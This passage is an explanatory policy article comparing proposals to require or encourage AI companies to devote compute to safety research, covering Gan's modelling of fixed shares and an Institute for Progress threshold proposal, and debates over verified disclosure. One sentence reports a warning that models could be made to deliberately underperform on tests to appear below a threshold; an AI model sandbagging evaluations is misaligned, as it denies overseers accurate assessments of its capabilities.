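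Projects that combine safety and capability research make a minimum share hard to set as well as hard to enforce. Gan compared fixed shares under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capability, a share chosen in advance produced a risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest that a better-informed choice from the same set of shares could have achieved, at the baseline limit on customers' losses.

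If safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Capability then arrives sooner than the regulator expected and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety research. Learning in advance whether safety research had this side effect would have removed the largest gap, but learning whether it was unproductive would not have reduced it.

This result gives regulators a reason to study how often safety research improves capability, even if they rely on publication for enforcement. It does not show that research quality is unimportant, because Gan's cases include weak safety research but no worthless research. A fixed share can also be close to the best available choice and still leave a very high risk. In the case that combined weak research, poor transfer to stronger models and the side effect on capability, the chance of catastrophe was 98 percent.

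Gan assumed that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Those figures also come from the AI Futures Project's example. If a company learned nothing about safety, moving compute from capability research to safety research at constant shares would increase the risk, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability without being better prepared for it.

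The trivial studies in the invented example would not quite produce that result, because in Gan's baseline a company also learns from the models it has in use. Slowing capability research can still help by giving that learning more time, but the chips used for the studies would add nothing beyond the delay.

Gan also assumes that outsiders can observe how a company uses its compute, that the government can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own, so a company in this model cannot decouple. His figures describe what a minimum share could do if companies used the compute as intended, and a real requirement would presumably do less.

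### Waiting for a threshold

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a different proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues. They would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, without requiring any share of compute for now. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of that research. Those resources could go to safety research, protecting society against the effects of new AI, or bringing existing AI to more users.

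They mainly argue that a slowdown has real downsides, such as delayed medical treatments, while the dangers of automated AI research are still uncertain. They want measures that would be cheap or useful even if the dangers turned out to be small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, they write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. A permanent 25 percent floor would be hard to justify by that standard, because companies would have to pay for it whether or not the dangers appeared.

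The proposal also allows a company to respond to a threshold by serving more customers, without doing any safety research, which would reduce the pressure to invent safety projects. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could still make their models deliberately underperform on tests to appear to be below a threshold, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

The two groups disagree most clearly about disclosure. Fist and colleagues would like companies to publish how they divide their compute, but they advise against requiring this by law and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. They also want the government to invest in technology for verifying how chips are used. Lifland argues that conditional rules also need verified disclosures, because someone must be able to check that a company required to restrict its research has done so.

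Lifland seems right about this, at least for any rule that moves compute from one use to another. Without records from before the threshold, a company could report a large increase in safety research just by starting to count work it was already doing. Fist and colleagues also suggest that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could subsidize compute for companies' alignment teams. A subsidy would avoid the cost of a mandate, but the agency would have the same trouble telling new research from relabeled old research.
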